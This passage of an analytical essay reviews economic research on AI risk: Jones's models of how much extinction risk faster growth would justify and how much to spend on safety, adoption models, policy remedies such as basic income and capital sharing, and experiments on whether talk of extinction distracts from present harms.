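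A more basic problem is that the formula assumes everyone shares in the growth. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers an AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the share that goes to ordinary households. Those households would then consume 25 percent less than before. People who expect that have a reason to save more, which would push interest rates down. The fall in yields that Andrews and Farboodi found could therefore reflect a fear of losing out to AI rather than a belief that AI won't matter much.

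The same reasoning makes the high prices of AI shares harder to interpret. They might mean that investors expect large profits, but in a model by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, investors also buy the shares as insurance, because they would gain value if an AI breakthrough took away people's incomes. With a 1 percent chance of such a breakthrough each year, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much as others relative to their dividends. A risk of extinction narrows the gap, because nobody would be left to benefit from the insurance. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's short outline, and he admits that one of its other results is wrong as written. The insurance argument does not depend on that result, but the factor of two depends on guesses about how badly households would fare and how much they dislike risk.

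## Does the difference change what should be done?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while forecasters still disagree. Cost-benefit analysis, which subtracts the value of some people's losses from the value of other people's gains, works reasonably well for marginal harms. It works much less well for irreversible losses, though a few economists have tried to calculate how much risk of such a loss would be worth taking.

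### Losses that people can make good

Suppose a hospital chain buys software that saves $10 million a year and replaces 100 billing clerks, who find new jobs that pay $20,000 less. The chain could cover the clerks' combined loss of $2 million a year and still be $8 million better off. Whether anyone compensates them is a political question, but payroll records show how much they lost, and the clerks are still there to receive the money. If the estimate was wrong, the government can change the payments or the chain can hire people back. Governments also make thousands of such decisions, so their mistakes partly cancel out.

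If AI caused human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, nobody could compensate the victims or learn from the mistake. Averages are also misleading when no later gains can make up for one bad result. A gamble with a 99 percent chance of doubling everyone's income and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone looks excellent judged by average income. A society that took it every year would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century.

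Economists can still put a price on a small risk of death. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly what a large group of people would pay between them for a safety measure expected to save one of their lives. It is doubtful whether that price applies to extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that having children partly offsets the risk of one's own death, but nothing offsets the risk that everyone dies.

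### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using the AI raises consumption by a proportion *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. Another year is worth it as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An average American's year of life is worth about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the cost is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and society should stop immediately. Jones made up both risks to show how sensitive the answer is.

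As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and *v* rises, so at some point they should stop using the AI even if the yearly risk stays at 1 percent. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which Jones measures with a parameter *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which can rise without limit. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

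In Jones's second model, society risks extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table gives the highest risk that society should accept, depending on what it gets in return.

| What AI brings if people survive | *γ* just above 1 | *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| 10 percent growth, and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% |
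| Unlimited consumption, and lives twice as long | 95% | 30% |

When *γ* is 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7 percent. The acceptable risk is this low because, by Jones's figures, an average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that any amount of money could bring, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the rest.

The right-hand column is more believable because most estimates of *γ* from people's behaviour are above 1. A society with *γ* at 1 or below would also accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption, an implication Jones finds unappealing. However, the column describes average Americans. Someone who can barely afford food is much further from the ceiling and could reasonably accept a larger gamble.

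Longer lives change the answer because a second century of life may be worth as much as the first, whereas the value of extra consumption levels off. Jones assumes that AI-driven medicine cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. If society also cares much more about the distant future, the acceptable risk passes 90 percent in the case of unlimited consumption, because all the later generations would live longer too.

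The typical AI researcher's estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similar is therefore about at Jones's limit without the medical gains and far below it with them. But his model compares only adopting the AI now with never adopting it, and Jones acknowledges that waiting until the AI is safer might be better. In his numbers, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 5 percent of the population, people whom better medicine would have saved. Ignoring lost growth, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 5 percentage points. Later work on the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, also found that a pause was best under some assumptions.

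Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, because extinction would also prevent everything that would have come afterwards. If they are right, all the limits in the table are too high.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached a much stricter limit. They calculate that if AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and *γ* is 1.5, society should accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction. If *γ* is 1, the limit is 45 percent.

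The strict figure deserves little weight, because it implies that a year of life is worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With Jones's value, the same formula gives a limit of about 16 percent. More usefully, Growiec and Prettner argue that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably choose for everyone, in which case a limit that suits the average person does not help much. These leaders' careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks, and they may also feel that competitors leave them no choice.

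### What is it worth paying to lower the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies will develop AI anyway and asked how much a country should pay to make it safer. Covid-19 had a death rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

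In the main example, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could eliminate. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the optimal amount averaged 8.1 percent. In about a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These results count only people who are already alive.

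These percentages look far too high, even using Jones's value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The model seems to count the cost of only one year of spending but the benefit of all ten.

A simpler calculation still supports spending a fair amount. One percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per American, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1 percent, or a sixtieth if it is 5 percent. Nobody knows how much safety the money would buy, but the required reduction is small enough that finding out seems worthwhile.

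In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to reduce catastrophic risks, even if governments give no weight to people in the distant future. They warn that arguments based on all future generations are unacceptable in a democracy because they would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

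Growiec and Prettner's "paradox of doom" suggests that governments may spend too little on preventing extinction because a greater risk can weaken the motive to reduce it. People who think the world might end soon have less reason to invest in the future, and preventing extinction is one such investment.

### When it pays to wait

Most harms from AI would fall between a clerk's lost wages and extinction. Schools might come to depend on a chatbot, for example, then discover that it stops children learning and find it very hard to give up. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might do this sort of damage.

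In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will prove disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up. The disaster then does damage worth between one and five times what those industries produce with the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, from 20 percent at the start to about 13 percent after ten years and about 3 percent after 40.

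The best policy is to start with industries where the damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

There is reason to wait longer before adopting a more capable technology, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because rapid later growth would make up for much of what is lost by delaying. But industries where the possible damage is small compared with the benefits should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

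Without regulation, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to adopt AI. A single tax on AI would slow adoption in every industry without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxes that vary by industry, or a temporary ban in the industries where AI could do the most harm.

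Acemoglu and Lensman's case for patience assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. If hospitals could discover an AI's faults only by using it, they would learn little by waiting, and a careful trial in a few hospitals would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this. Their model is also about adoption, so it does not cover a disaster that begins inside an AI company before any other firm has bought the product.

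Gans is more doubtful about restricting a technology in advance. In a paper on regulating harmful innovations, he finds that rules applied after the fact, especially those that make companies pay for the damage they cause, work better in many situations. Regulators know little about a new technology at first, while courts can use what people have learned since. Liability suits harms like a faulty diagnosis or a biased hiring program. It cannot deter a company from causing a harm so large that the company could never pay for it, or one that would destroy the courts.

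### Matching the remedy to the problem

Retraining helps a displaced clerk only if some employer wants the new skill. Wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference between their old and new wages, also assumes that they can find another job. Suppose it covers half the loss of a clerk whose pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000. If one worker in a hundred is in this position, the scheme costs $50 a year per worker. If everyone's pay fell from $50,000 to $10,000, it would cost $20,000 a year per worker, twice what each would then earn.

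If paid work ended, most people would need an income from capital. It could come from a universal basic income, which pays everyone regularly, or from universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the machines and the companies that own them. Growiec and colleagues think only policies that share the income from computing hardware and robots would then permanently reduce inequality. A basic income could do so if taxes on capital funded it and it rose with capital income.

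A fixed payment would soon shrink relative to the economy. In the United States, $15,000 a year is about 18 percent of GDP per person. If GDP per person grew by 10 percent a year and the payment stayed the same, it would be less than 3 percent after 20 years. If a country relied on foreign-owned AI, much of the income it needed to share would go abroad.

Shares are probably safer than payments, since a government can cut payments in its next budget, and people whose work nobody needs would have less power to stop it. Preventing a loss of control calls for different measures. Governments could limit how capable or independent AI systems become until developers can show that they control them. They could also require outside tests before companies use a model, even internally. Rival countries would need a verifiable agreement, because a country that slowed down alone might fall behind. These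 limits would do little for a clerk who had already lost a job to ordinary software.

Some remedies conflict with each other. A basic income that depended on AI profits would give voters a reason to oppose a pause in AI development, because a pause could cut their payments. Strict licensing might make AI safer while leaving a few companies with most of the income and political influence. Freely downloadable models would spread that power more widely, but nobody could withdraw one that turned out to be dangerous. A tax on computing power could slow AI development, which would be a drawback to someone who expected an ordinary technology but might be a benefit to someone who wanted more time to make AI safe.

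Other measures are worth having whichever view is right. Governments need to know how firms use AI, whose wages are falling and what goes wrong inside AI companies. They need staff who can test models themselves, and legal power to stop a dangerous one quickly. Hospitals, banks and power companies should be able to keep running for a while without AI. The tax system should be able to collect more from capital if wages shrink. Most of these measures would help with an ordinary technology too, and several would build the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan favour.

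*Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should start building their ability to act now, because rules made early may be badly designed, but waiting may mean missing the chance to act. Even a prepared government may still face the hardest choice, which is whether to stop a very profitable AI system on uncertain evidence. People who expect AI to be an ordinary technology will reasonably want stronger evidence than people who fear extinction.

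### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think the debate about extinction already does damage by drawing attention away from present harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the Lords' view and adds that wealthy countries' focus on extinction can hide harm that people in poorer countries already suffer.

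An essay in Undark, a science magazine, suggests that AI companies warn about a hypothetical disaster because doing so demands little of them, whereas dealing with present harms would require sacrifices. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a company's warnings, but it does not show that the danger is small. A self-interested company can still be correct, and many people who give such warnings do not work for AI companies.

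In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

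After reading the headlines about catastrophe, people rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, participants rated present harms as 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

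This is good evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about anything else. But participants could give every danger a high rating, while parliaments have limited time and research funds have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after people had read a few headlines, not the effects of years of such coverage or whether it changes which laws pass and which researchers get grants. Critics who worry about those effects could still be right.

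How much the two concerns compete depends on the policy. Money spent on research into controlling superintelligence can't also be spent on studying biased hiring software. But a law that makes companies report serious failures and let outsiders test their models would help with both. Gilardi said the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.
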